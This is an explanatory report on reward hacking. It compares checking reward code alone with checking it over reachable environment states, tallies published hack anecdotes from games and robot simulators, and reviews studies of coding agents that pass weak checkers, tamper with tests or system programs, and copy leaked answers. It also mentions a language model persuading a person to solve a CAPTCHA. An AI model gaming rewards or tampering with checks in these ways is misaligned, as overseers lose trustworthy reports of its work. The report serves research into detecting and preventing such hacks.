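# Checking Reward Code Alone or Over the States Its Environment Can Reach

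## What is the difference between checking reward code alone and checking it with its environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the contents of a folder, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the surroundings move to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, which becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

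The *environment* is everything that determines the next state after an action. It may be a physics simulator, a game engine, or a sandbox with its files and processes, along with any wrapper code that starts and ends episodes. The *reward code* is often a much shorter program that reads state variables and returns a number. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of a robot-learning toolkit from NVIDIA, is a library of such functions, most only a few lines long.

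Language models also write reward code. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks, and they beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. A script gave GPT-4 only the parts of the environment's source code that specify the state and action variables. The prompt therefore showed which variables the reward code could read, but little of how the simulator produces their values.

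A *reward hack* is behavior that earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduce the idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function and uses it to get an enormous reward. To the agent, they write, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". As one defense against hacks of this kind, they suggest formal verification, which is mathematical proof about a program's behavior.

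Such a proof has to cover some set of states, and the two natural choices are all inputs that the reward code's types allow, or only the states that an agent can bring about. The first choice requires only the reward code, while the second also requires an analysis of the environment. The results can differ greatly for the same few lines of code.

### A reward for touching a ball

Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot finger to touch a ball of radius 0.05 meters. The reward grows as the fingertip, treated as a point, gets closer to the ball's center:

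```python
def reward(fingertip, ball_center):
    d = distance(fingertip, ball_center)   # in meters
    return 1 / (d + 0.01)
```

The constant 0.01 prevents division by zero when d is zero. Real reward code uses the same form. *Isaac Gym*, the paper on an earlier NVIDIA simulator, describes a task in which a robot hand turns a cube to a target orientation. One reward term is 1/(|rot_dist| + 0.1), where rot_dist is the remaining angle, so that term can never exceed 10. For a similar task, Ma and colleagues print a reward that includes a term based on the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object's position.

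How large can the fingertip reward get? It depends on how small d can get:

| What is true of the distance d | Smallest d (m) | Largest reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any distance is possible | 0 | 100 |
| The ball is solid | 0.05 | 16.7 |
| The finger can sink 0.04 m into the ball | 0.01 | 50 |

Each of these numbers is a *reward bound*, meaning that the reward for one step provably never exceeds it in any state in a given set.

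The bound of 100 follows from the code and the fact that distances are never negative, so it holds in any simulator used with the code, even a bad one. The bound is loose, because the reward reaches 100 only when the fingertip is at the exact center of the ball.

A designer working on paper would probably arrive at the bound of 16.7 by assuming that a finger cannot enter the ball. The code does not enforce this assumption, so whether it holds depends on the simulator. Many simulators let bodies overlap slightly when they press together, because of how their contact solvers (the parts that compute the forces between touching bodies) work. If this simulator allows an overlap of 0.04 meters, the bound is wrong.

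The bound of 50 is correct for that simulator, and it is the number the designer needs. At every step that an agent keeps its finger pushed into the ball, it earns three times what it would earn by resting the finger on the surface. The bound cannot be derived from the reward code alone, because the 0.04 comes from the simulator.

None of the three bounds shows whether a high reward goes to the right behavior. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that when the available variables miss an important aspect of a task, a generated reward can be implemented precisely and still be misaligned with the intended behavior. Amodei and colleagues similarly note that capping rewards limits extreme ones but doesn't stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes.

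### Three nested sets of states

The comparison works for any reward code and uses three sets. The *declared input space*, D, contains all values that the types and stated ranges of the code's inputs allow. The *reachable states*, R, are those that some sequence of actions can produce from an allowed starting state. V contains the states that one particular trained policy visits.

A trained policy visits only reachable states, so V lies inside R. As long as the environment respects the declared types and ranges, R lies inside D. The largest reward over each set then obeys

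max over V ≤ max over R ≤ max over D,

because any state that attains a reward in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one. Suppose a trained policy hovers near the ball and never brings the fingertip closer than 0.09 meters to the center. Its largest reward is 10. In the simulator with the soft ball, the chain reads 10 ≤ 50 ≤ 100.

The lowest and highest numbers are easy to get. Running the policy and logging its rewards gives a lower bound on the reachable maximum, and analyzing the code alone gives an upper bound. Here the two differ by a factor of ten. The logged figure also goes out of date, because another week of training may produce a policy that finds the soft ball. A bound over R still holds after any further training because it covers every sequence of actions.

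The gap between D and R is wide in practice. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* documents another version of the cube-turning task. It declares the observations as 157 numbers, each between minus infinity and infinity. A table on the same page lists them as joint angles within the joints' limits, orientations of unit length, previous actions between −1 and 1, and a goal position that never changes.

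The reward for that task shows how much the choice of set can matter. The code alone establishes that no real-valued input yields more than 12, because the rotation term gives at most 10, a success bonus adds 2, and the remaining terms only subtract. One penalty is 10 times the cube's distance from its goal, so it has no limit over the declared space, where that distance can be anything. In the running environment, an episode ends once the cube is 0.24 meters away, which keeps the penalty below 2.4 on every step before the last. On the last step, the penalty depends on how far the cube can travel in a hundredth of a second, which again depends on the simulator.

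Theoretical work on reward hacking tends to assume that this gap doesn't exist. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that assumes all states are reachable. Under this definition, the reward the agent trains on and a true reward that captures what the designer wants are a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite order. If the true reward in the ball example is 1 for resting on the surface and 0 for being inside the ball, the pair is hackable, because the code scores the sinking policy above the resting one, 50 to 16.7, and the true reward ranks them the other way. Making the ball solid removes the sinking policy without changing the code.

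Other pairs of policies will remain, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomized policy counts, two reward functions are unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Almost any reward code is therefore hackable in this strict sense. A designer can hope to learn from an analysis which hacks a given environment allows and how much reward each one earns.

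Their notation also shows why unreachable states do no harm. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times the policy's discounted count of visits to that pair. A state that no policy can visit has a count of zero, so its reward adds nothing to the sum, however large it is.

### Sound analysis and false alarms

Static analysis means studying a program's behavior without running the program. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains one of its main theories with a picture in which each possible execution is a curve and the erroneous states form a forbidden zone. Testing follows only some of the curves, so it may miss one that enters the zone. An analyzer computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible state and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set does not overlap the forbidden zone, no real execution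 can enter the zone.

An analysis is *sound* if it misses no behavior within the set of inputs it assumes. The drawback is that a sound analysis can raise a *false alarm*, a warning about a state or value that cannot occur when the program runs in its environment. This happens when the over-approximation includes forbidden states that no real execution reaches.

Suppose the designer of the ball task decides that the reward must never exceed 20. An analysis over all distances finds a maximum of 100 and raises an alarm. The alarm is false if the simulator keeps the ball solid, since the true maximum is then 16.7, but it reveals a real hack if the simulator lets the finger sink into the ball. The reward code and the warning are the same in both cases, so reading the code more carefully can't show whether the alarm is false.

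The designer might remove the alarm by adding an *environment assumption*, a stated restriction on the inputs that the environment is supposed to respect. If the assumption is that d is at least 0.05, the analyzer reports 16.7 and no alarm. The analysis is still sound in the sense just given, because it covers every input the assumption allows. But the assumption has shrunk D so that it no longer contains R, and in the soft-ball simulator the excluded states have the highest rewards.

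Stated bounds can also be wrong in smaller ways. Isaac Lab has a function that returns 1 − tanh(distance/std), where std is a positive constant that sets the scale. The documentation gives the range as [0, 1), which excludes 1, but the code returns exactly 1 at distance zero. This error has little consequence, but it shows that a documented bound cannot replace a proof.

In the same library, the code alone is enough to bound some reward functions but not others. A penalty for excessive joint speed clips each joint's contribution to at most 1, so the total cannot exceed the number of joints, whatever the simulator does. A penalty for contact forces has no clip, and only the forces the simulator can generate limit its size. Checking the code alone therefore can't rule out arbitrarily large values.

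### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineers have long called these two kinds of analysis *open-loop* and *closed-loop*. A controller reads a sensor, computes a command and sends it to a machine, whose response changes the next sensor reading. Open-loop analysis ignores this feedback and examines the program alone, allowing its inputs to take any values within fixed ranges. Closed-loop analysis examines the program together with a model of the environment that produces those inputs.

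In *Control software analysis, Part I Open-loop properties*, Feron and Alegre (2008) analyze a controller for a mass on a spring. The program, about twenty lines of C, reads a sensor value, clips it to between −1 and 1, updates two internal variables and outputs a force. To show that everything the program computes stays bounded, they write conditions on the variables before and after each instruction and check that each condition leads to the next. The argument doesn't use the spring, because the code itself limits the input to the range the argument needs.

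The controller's program alone does not determine whether the controller steadies the mass. *Control software analysis, Part II Closed-loop properties* (2008), by the same two authors, therefore models the mass and spring as a second program that runs alongside the first. Each program sends a value to the other and waits for a reply, and the conditions now describe the variables of both programs jointly. The conclusion is stronger but narrower. It holds only when the mass starts within a certain region of positions and speeds, and it applies only to this spring, whereas the open-loop result would hold for any machine connected to the controller.

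Cousot (2005), in *Integrating Physical Systems in the Static Analysis of Embedded Control Software*, reports that open-loop analysis with the analyzer ASTRÉE proved large aircraft control programs free of run-time errors such as overflows. The analysis needed no assumptions about the aircraft, except perhaps ranges for a very few input variables. But Cousot argues that analyzing stability, or which states are reachable in actual use, requires a model of the physical system.

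Questions about reward code can also be open-loop or closed-loop. "Can this function divide by zero?" and "Can it ever return more than 100?" are open-loop, while "Can an agent in this simulator collect more than 20?" is closed-loop. The comparison with control software is limited, because a learning agent moves toward whatever earns it reward, while a spring does not seek out inputs that its controller handles badly. Training may end in a reachable state that random motion would almost never hit, so rarity is a weak reason to leave a state out of the analysis.

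### Why analyzers approximate

It would be convenient to have a tool that takes any reward code and any environment and returns the exact reachable maximum. No such tool can exist for programs in general. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide a property of what programs compute, unless the property holds for all of them or for none. (Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.)

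Reward code could, for example, run another program to the end and then return 1,000. Its reward stays below 100 exactly when the other program never finishes. A tool that could always decide whether the reward stays below 100 could therefore always decide whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

Automated reasoning about software therefore generally has to approximate, as Møller and Schwartzbach write in their course text *Static Program Analysis*. With the right kind of approximation, it can still cover every possible execution and give guarantees, which testing cannot.

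Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and short reward code is often such a case. For example, the exact maximum of 1/(d + 0.01) over d ≥ 0 is easy to find by hand. The simulator that produces d is a far larger program, so an analyzer has to approximate its behavior. Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a simulator on a real computer, because memory is finite and an analyzer could in principle list every state. In practice there are too many states to list, since the 157 observations of the MotrixLab hand, at 32 bits each, already allow 2⁵⁰²⁴ combinations.

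## How many reward hacks in games and robot simulators come from the reward, and how many from the environment?

In the published collections of reward hacks, about as many hacks come from faults in the reward as from faults in the environment, and a large share doesn't fit cleanly into either group. The collections consist of anecdotes, so this split may be a poor guide to how often each kind of hack happens. It also depends on how one decides whether the reward or the environment was at fault, which is harder than it sounds.

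### Assigning a hack to a side

Several groups have made roughly the same distinction between reward hacks that come from the reward and those that come from the environment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article for the AI company DeepMind whose title is another common name for reward hacking, treats agents that exploit simulator bugs as a separate class. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) names two causes of reward hacking in simulation: a simplification or bug in the simulator, and a gap between the reward the designer implemented and the one the designer intended.

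Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning. They write that some hacks exploit a flawed reward signal, with behavior that is valid under the scoring rules but misses the underlying goal. Others exploit an environment with too few constraints, where the reward may be reasonable but a glitch or an omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. The usual repair is to revise what the agent earns reward for in the first case and to fix the environment in the second. They add that the categories overlap, because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

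The overlap is easiest to see in three cases from games.

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers followed standard practice and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

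Circling in the lagoon keeps earning points only because the targets come back and three of them stand within one turning circle. If each target vanished for good after a hit, the lagoon would yield no more points after one lap under the same scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues classify this hack as a reward problem, as most people would, but they doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a slightly different track, and they conclude that one cannot analyze the reward function alone. Checking each step's reward against a bound would not have exposed the hack, because each hit earns an ordinary reward and only the sum over the episode is abnormal.

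The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that regenerate. The agents learned to leave enemy Protoss units alive, wait for their shields to recover, and damage them again.

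Suppose an enemy unit starts with 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. If damage were permanent, the unit could yield at most 150. That limit assumes that the environment never raises either number, and code that rewards each drop doesn't enforce this. If shields regenerate, agents that keep the unit alive can earn up to 50 more each time its shields refill, and only the length of the episode limits the total. Regenerating shields are a normal part of StarCraft II, not a bug.

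Agents in the same benchmark learned a stranger hack in early experiments that gave no extra rewards for intermediate progress. They ran out of the simulator's "field of control", so the simulator handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent, which was fairly competent and fought for them. The reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought they were training agents to fight until they looked at the agents' behavior.

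The researchers fixed this by changing the environment's boundary logic so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the case as an environmental weakness. They write that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents whenever the program took over, the same behavior would count as hacking the reward function and would appear in the other half of their chapter.

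This is an odd property for a category, because the agents had finished acting before anyone repaired anything, and their behavior doesn't determine which label the case should get.

### Repair one side and hold the other fixed

Still, attribution by repair has the advantage that researchers can carry it out. They can change only the reward code, train again, and see whether the hack disappears. Then they can restore the reward code and do the same with only the environment changed.

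Many hacks pass this test for both the reward and the environment, including the soft-ball hack from the previous section. Making the ball solid removes the hack, but so does replacing d in the reward code with the larger of d and 0.05, because a fingertip inside the ball then earns no more than one on the surface.

If the test allows any change, nearly every hack can be fixed through either the reward or the environment. Reward code that can read the whole state can subtract a million points in any state the designer dislikes, and the environment can end the episode there. The test separates cases only if the repair must leave the intended task unchanged. Turning off shield regeneration would stop the farming, but the agents would then be learning a different game, so that hack belongs with the reward. The boat remains ambiguous because a designer could reward progress around the course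 or stop the targets from reappearing, and the task would still be a boat race either way.

Repairing the reward can also require changing the environment. For example, a penalty for leaving the field of control works only if the reward code can read which program controls the units. If it can't, a programmer first has to change the environment wrapper to supply that variable.

Huck and colleagues ran something close to the full test, but for a different purpose. They wanted to find dangerous situations involving a mobile robot in a factory, so they trained a simulated worker to cause collisions with it. At each step the worker's reward was a risk score. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds. If there was no contact but the robot was moving, the score was e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the worker and the robot. Otherwise it was zero. An episode ended when there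 was a critical collision, when the robot reached its goal, or after 30 simulated seconds.

The worker often learned to trigger the robot's emergency stop instead of colliding with it. The worker walked in front of the robot until the robot's laser scanner triggered the stop, moved away so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. This can earn as much reward as a collision. At d = 1 a step earns about 0.37, so without discounting, roughly 270 such steps match the smallest reward for a collision, and a critical collision ends the episode.

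The researchers first changed the environment to end the episode if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for long without a collision. The hack became less of a problem but did not go away. They then changed the reward to give the worker only the highest risk score of the episode, given once at the end. They found no reward hacking in those runs, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the configuration.

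On this evidence, the hack came from the reward, because changing the reward removed it and changing the environment did not. But a better rule for ending episodes might have worked too, so a failed repair is weaker evidence than a successful one. Huck and colleagues also explain that designers fail to foresee such hacks because they write the reward for individual states and actions, while the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over whole paths, which depend partly on the simulator's dynamics.

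Researchers in a hurry often change the reward and the environment at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the hack. In a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues describe, the play area originally had no edges, and the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside it. The hack stopped, but the outcome doesn't show whether the penalty was needed. Dharna and colleagues classify this case as an environment problem and say it could easily have been classified as a reward problem.

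Two hacks elsewhere in their collection involve reward code that misread the state. In Minecraft, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment can make the item appear without crafting it. The item is useless, but the reward code counted it as obtained. The game did not register a crafting event, so reward code that checked for such events would have given no reward. Fixing the game's glitch would also have prevented the hack. In NetHack, a dungeon game, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat a yellow mold on the first level, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the reward code counted it as the Oracle. The agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40% this way. Hallucination is an intended part of NetHack, so the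 fault here lies in the reward code, which checked what was on the screen rather than which character was really there.

### Counts in two collections

Dharna and colleagues classify six anecdotes as flaws in reward and score functions and six as weaknesses in the environment. Three of the twelve don't involve games or robots: an image translator that hid data in its output, an electronic circuit that picked up radio signals, and a language model that persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. That leaves five anecdotes in the reward group and four in the environment group.

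The counts are so small that one doubtful case decides which is larger, and several cases are doubtful. One of the five reward cases is a robot claw that learned from human judgments of video clips. It learned to block the camera's view of the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. This looks more like a change to the environment than to the reward under the repair criterion, since the judges' instructions stayed the same.

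In another reward case, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for screens that looked new. It stopped exploring and stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different images. Raising the reward's novelty threshold fixed the problem. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the problem required a combination of a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations, and an agent that saw raw pixels.

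One of the four environment cases is arguably not a hack, because the researchers were looking for unusual gaits. To see what their algorithm could find, they removed the rule that ends an episode when a simulated humanoid falls. The humanoid surprised them by falling over and propelling itself along with its hips.

An earlier collection shows much the same balance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about programs that evolve. Such a system copies candidate solutions with random changes and, in most engineering uses, keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*, which serves as the reward. The paper sorts the anecdotes into four categories. In "misspecified fitness functions", the function measures something other than what the experimenter wanted. In "unintended debugging", evolution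 exploits a bug in software or hardware. The other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble living things.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" has five headings under misspecified fitness and six under unintended debugging. Some headings contain several stories, so counting stories would give different numbers. The paper's authors suspect that surprises in digital evolution most often come from a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. The heading counts don't support this, but the authors had also heard many stories that they left out.

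Lehman and colleagues' classification also has doubtful cases. In one project, an evolutionary algorithm searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. It put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, and the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues classify this as misspecified fitness, although the physicists repaired a model of physics. When a simulator computes the score directly, it may be impossible to separate the reward from the environment.

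### A tally of Krakovna's list

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) introduced a public list of hacks that draws on earlier collections and readers' submissions. It is meant to include only clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. A later copy, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries, most of which give the intended goal, the goal the designer specified and the behavior.

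The list does not sort its entries by whether the hack comes from the reward or the environment, so the tally here is this report's own. It covers 60 entries, leaving out nine about models that generate text or images because those involve no environment in the sense used here.

Ideally the tally would use attribution by repair, but few entries mention a repair. It instead sorts entries by whether the environment worked as its makers designed it to. If it did, and the agent was rewarded for something other than the intended goal, the entry counts under the reward. If the hack depended on a malfunction, such as a physics error, a game bug, or a mistake in a learned model of the environment, the entry counts under the environment. Everything else goes under "both or unclear", including cases where a missing constraint could have been added to either the reward or the environment. Where Lehman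 and colleagues or Dharna and colleagues describe the same case in more detail, the tally uses the facts they report but classifies the case by these rules instead of theirs.

| Side | Entries | Titles in the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 23 | Bicycle; Boat race; Dying to Teleport; Evolved creatures (falling, pole vaulting); Football; Goal classifiers; Lego stacking; Line following robot; Long legs; Minitaur; Overkill; Pancake; Program repair (sorting); Reward modeling (four entries); Road Runner; Robot hand; Running gaits; Soccer; Walker |
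| Environment | 20 | Aircraft landing; Ceiling; Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, suffocation, twitching); Half Cheetah spinning; Model-based planner; Montezuma's Revenge (room); Player Disappearance; Qbert (cliff, million); Sonic; Strategy game crashing; Superweapons; Tic-tac-toe memory bomb; Walking up walls; Wall Sensor Stack; World Models |
| Both or unclear | 17 | Block moving; Eurisko (authorship, fleet); Go pass; Gripper; Hide-and-seek; Impossible superposition; Indolent Cannibals; Logic gate; Molecule design; Montezuma's Revenge (key); Oscillator; Pinball nudging; Playing dead; Program repair (files); Tetris pass; Timing attack |

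Eight of the 60 entries concern circuits, molecules or ordinary programs. Seven of those are in the unclear group and one is in the reward group. The remaining 52 entries concern games, robots and simulated worlds, with 22 in the reward group, 20 in the environment group and 10 unclear.

We can't tell from the list whether more hacks come from the reward or the environment, because ten of the 52 entries are unclear. The environment's share would be 58% if all ten belonged to it and 38% if none did. The list suggests that neither source is negligible, at least among hacks that people found worth recording.

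Another person applying the same rule would probably classify a few entries differently. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent made a key reappear, apparently through a flaw in the emulator, but an older copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, notes that this may be an intentional feature of the game. An algorithm that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing, which a designer could have prevented by removing the pause button or by changing the score. Dharna and colleagues attribute the circuit that picked up radio signals to the environment, but the fitness function also gave high scores to noise, so it counts as unclear in the tally.

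In six of the 22 reward cases, the reward came from human judgments or from a model trained on examples, and there was no short rule to check. In the other 16, the fault lay in a score or rule that a person wrote. A careful reader could have seen some of these faults in the rule itself. For example, one simulated robot was supposed to flip pancakes and earned reward for the time the pancake spent off the ground, so it threw the pancake as high as it could. In other cases, such as the boat race, a reader would also have needed the map.

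### Why the counts are not rates

These three collections agree partly because they share many cases and some of the same people sorted them. The older copy of Krakovna's list credits 14 of its 62 entries to Lehman and colleagues. Of the twelve reward hacks in the two main categories of *AI Finds A Way*, six also appear in Krakovna's list. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*.

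The anecdotes were also collected because they surprised someone. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's list grows when people notice it, and a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* reports a number of new submissions after a burst of public attention. Submissions change with people's interests. Of the nine entries that the later copy adds to the older one, seven concern text or image generators.

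Most hacks probably never appear in the literature. As Lehman and colleagues put it, "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused," and the stories survive mainly by word of mouth. There is no particular reason to expect both kinds of hack to go unreported equally often. A creature that shoots into the air because of a collision bug makes a better video than a robot that collects a shaping reward (an extra reward for intermediate progress) in a dull way. If researchers found 300 reward faults and published 5% of them, and found 100 environment faults and published 15%, the literature would contain 15 anecdotes of each kind, even though reward faults were three times as common.

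None of these collections has the denominator needed to calculate a rate, such as the number of trained policies that somebody inspected for hacks of either kind. The denominator would also have to specify the agents, because stronger agents find more hacks. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same NetHack environment without discovering the hallucination trick, and Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that their agent found it because it explored more deeply. In the arcade game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm discovered a bug worth nearly a million points that even the game's original developers did not know about, despite decades of play.

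Benchmarks with planted faults avoid some of these problems, but they measure how often agents exploit known faults. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2025), in *Reward hacking*, provide four environments with misspecified rewards, covering traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. They planted faults only in the rewards, so the share of agents that exploit them doesn't show how common environment faults are. To compare reward faults with environment faults, researchers would have to choose the tasks before training, inspect every resulting policy, and try repairing the reward and the environment separately for each hack.

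## How many reward hacks by coding agents come from the checker, and how many from the sandbox?

Published studies of coding agents differ widely on how many hacks come from the checker and how many from the sandbox. In a collection of 3,632 hacks, at least 58% seem to rely only on a checker that accepts bad work. In a benchmark whose prompts don't ask for hacks, fixing the checker helps about as much as fixing the sandbox. In one training run, more than 40% of the rewarded attempts at one kind of task involved copying code that the sandbox left accessible. Much of the difference comes from the studies' designs, so none of these figures is a general rate.

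### Test suites as reward code

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files on a computer. It usually works in a sandbox, an isolated system that holds the files for one task. The reward code, or *checker*, is a test suite or grading script that typically returns 1 if the work passes and 0 if it doesn't. The state consists of the file system, the installed programs and the running processes. A state is reachable if some sequence of commands, run with the agent's permissions, produces it from the starting files.

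Small details of this state can matter. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) describes a test in which agents play unfamiliar games. Early versions exposed enough information for an agent to recover a game's real identifier, so the designers had to keep the identifier out of files, process arguments, environment variables and responses from connected services.

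Reward bounds are less useful for coding agents than for robots, because a hack and an honest solution often earn the same reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the full tests or a weaker check, so the maximum was 3.5 with or without cheating. A designer would instead want to know whether the checker ever gives full reward to work that doesn't solve the problem.

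For the solution files, the declared input space and the reachable states are almost the same, because a coding agent can write any text into a file with one command, whereas a robot can't put its fingertip anywhere it likes. If the checker accepts some bad solution, an agent can therefore submit that solution, although it may be unlikely to think of it. The declared input space and the reachable states still differ for the tests, the system programs and the checker's own process. An agent should not be able to change these, but whether it can depends on the sandbox's permissions.

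Hacks by coding agents then fall into three groups, according to what a designer would have to examine to find them:

- **Bad work that passes.** The agent changes only files it is entitled to change, and the checker accepts a wrong or empty solution. The fault is in the checker.
- **Tampering.** The agent alters the tests, programs or data on which the checker relies. The fault is in the sandbox.
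- **Copied answers.** The agent finds a solution and submits it. The fault is again in the sandbox, but the final files may be identical to those of an honest solution, so a checker that sees only the files can't tell the difference. The designer has to ask what the agent can read, as well as what it can write.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides cheating into only two groups. "Solution contamination" means access to information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming" means exploiting a gap in the automated scoring. CAISI found several examples of both in its evaluation logs. Tampering would presumably count as grader gaming, as would exploiting weak tests, but the two need different fixes because better tests don't help if the agent can edit them.

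Hacks are hard to attribute to either the checker or the sandbox when the checker runs the agent's code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a common Python test runner that executes the agent's program and also loads other files the agent has supplied, which lets a submission interfere with the test run. The researchers also built a stricter evaluator that loads the solution in an isolated process, calls the required function on the same test inputs, and compares the outputs as text. This blocks the three kinds of interference they studied. Both evaluators used the same test cases, so the test cases were not at fault. The fault could be assigned to the checker for loading the files or to the sandbox for letting the agent put them there.

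Designers can avoid much of this problem by limiting what the checker takes from the agent's sandbox. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), the grader takes only a cleaned set of source-code changes, applies it in a fresh sandbox, and then adds the hidden tests. The agent's processes, installed packages and edits to tests no longer affect the reward, but the agent can still exploit weak tests or copy answers.

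### Hacks that researchers asked for

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched five public benchmarks for hackable tasks. The tasks cover areas such as system administration, machine learning and security, and each comes with its own tests. The researchers added an instruction to every prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended.

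In more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, 395 tasks looked hackable. A second round with more attempts per task confirmed 331 of them, or 18% of the 1,860. In that round, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made 6,289 attempts, of which 3,632 were hacks.

Each hack has one or more labels. The table lists the most relevant labels, and its last column sorts them by the distinction above, which is not part of the dataset.

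| What the agent did | Hacks | Share of 3,632 | Likely side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests with no real logic ("hollow implementation") | 2,243 | 62% | Checker |
| Made up the expected output | 1,071 | 29% | Checker |
| Met the wording of the task but not its intent | 849 | 23% | Checker |
| Read the checker's source or the answers | 529 | 15% | Sandbox |
| Replaced or patched system programs or libraries | 428 | 12% | Sandbox |
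| Altered shared inputs | 322 | 9% | Sandbox |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scoring | 236 | 6% | Unclear |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a hack can have more than one label. Including four categories that the table leaves out, the 3,632 hacks have 6,447 labels.

The counts still limit the possible split. The three sandbox labels occur 1,279 times in total, so at most 35% of the hacks have any of them. At least 15% do, since the most common label alone applies to that many. If manipulated timers and scores also count as sandbox hacks, the upper limit rises to 42%, so at least 58% of the hacks have no label suggesting that the agent needed more than a weak checker.

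The 62% for hollow implementations probably overestimates the checker's share, since "hollow" describes the solution rather than how it passed the check. An agent that replaces a system program may also leave the real work undone, so its hack can have both labels. An agent may also read the checker's source to learn how little it has to write.

Because the researchers asked for hacks, these numbers measure what is possible, not how often hacking happens. Given the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its second-round attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2%. An agent needs only one way to pass, so the shares may show which weakness was easiest to find, not how many weaknesses of each kind the tasks contain. Bercovich and colleagues note that the hacks are specific to individual tasks. A fault in the software that runs all the tasks could look different,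 and might more often lie in the sandbox.

A working hack proves that an agent can reach a bad state that earns reward. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) uses this idea to audit benchmarks before anyone relies on them. An auditing agent looks for known types of flaw and tries to produce a hack that gets the highest score without solving any problems. If the search finds nothing, the benchmark may still be hackable.

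### Hacks that nobody asked for

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. The prompt didn't mention hacking or monitoring. Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the models' logs. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

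Sequence manipulation, in which an agent skips required steps or fakes their results, was the most common category at 31%. Leakage, the use of answers or hints stored near the task, made up 24%. A figure caption gives tampering as 19% but also ranks it second, which contradicts the 24% for leakage. If these numbers are roughly right, leakage and tampering together make up 43% of the exploits, so the sandbox accounts for a larger share of exploits here than in *Terminal Wrench*.

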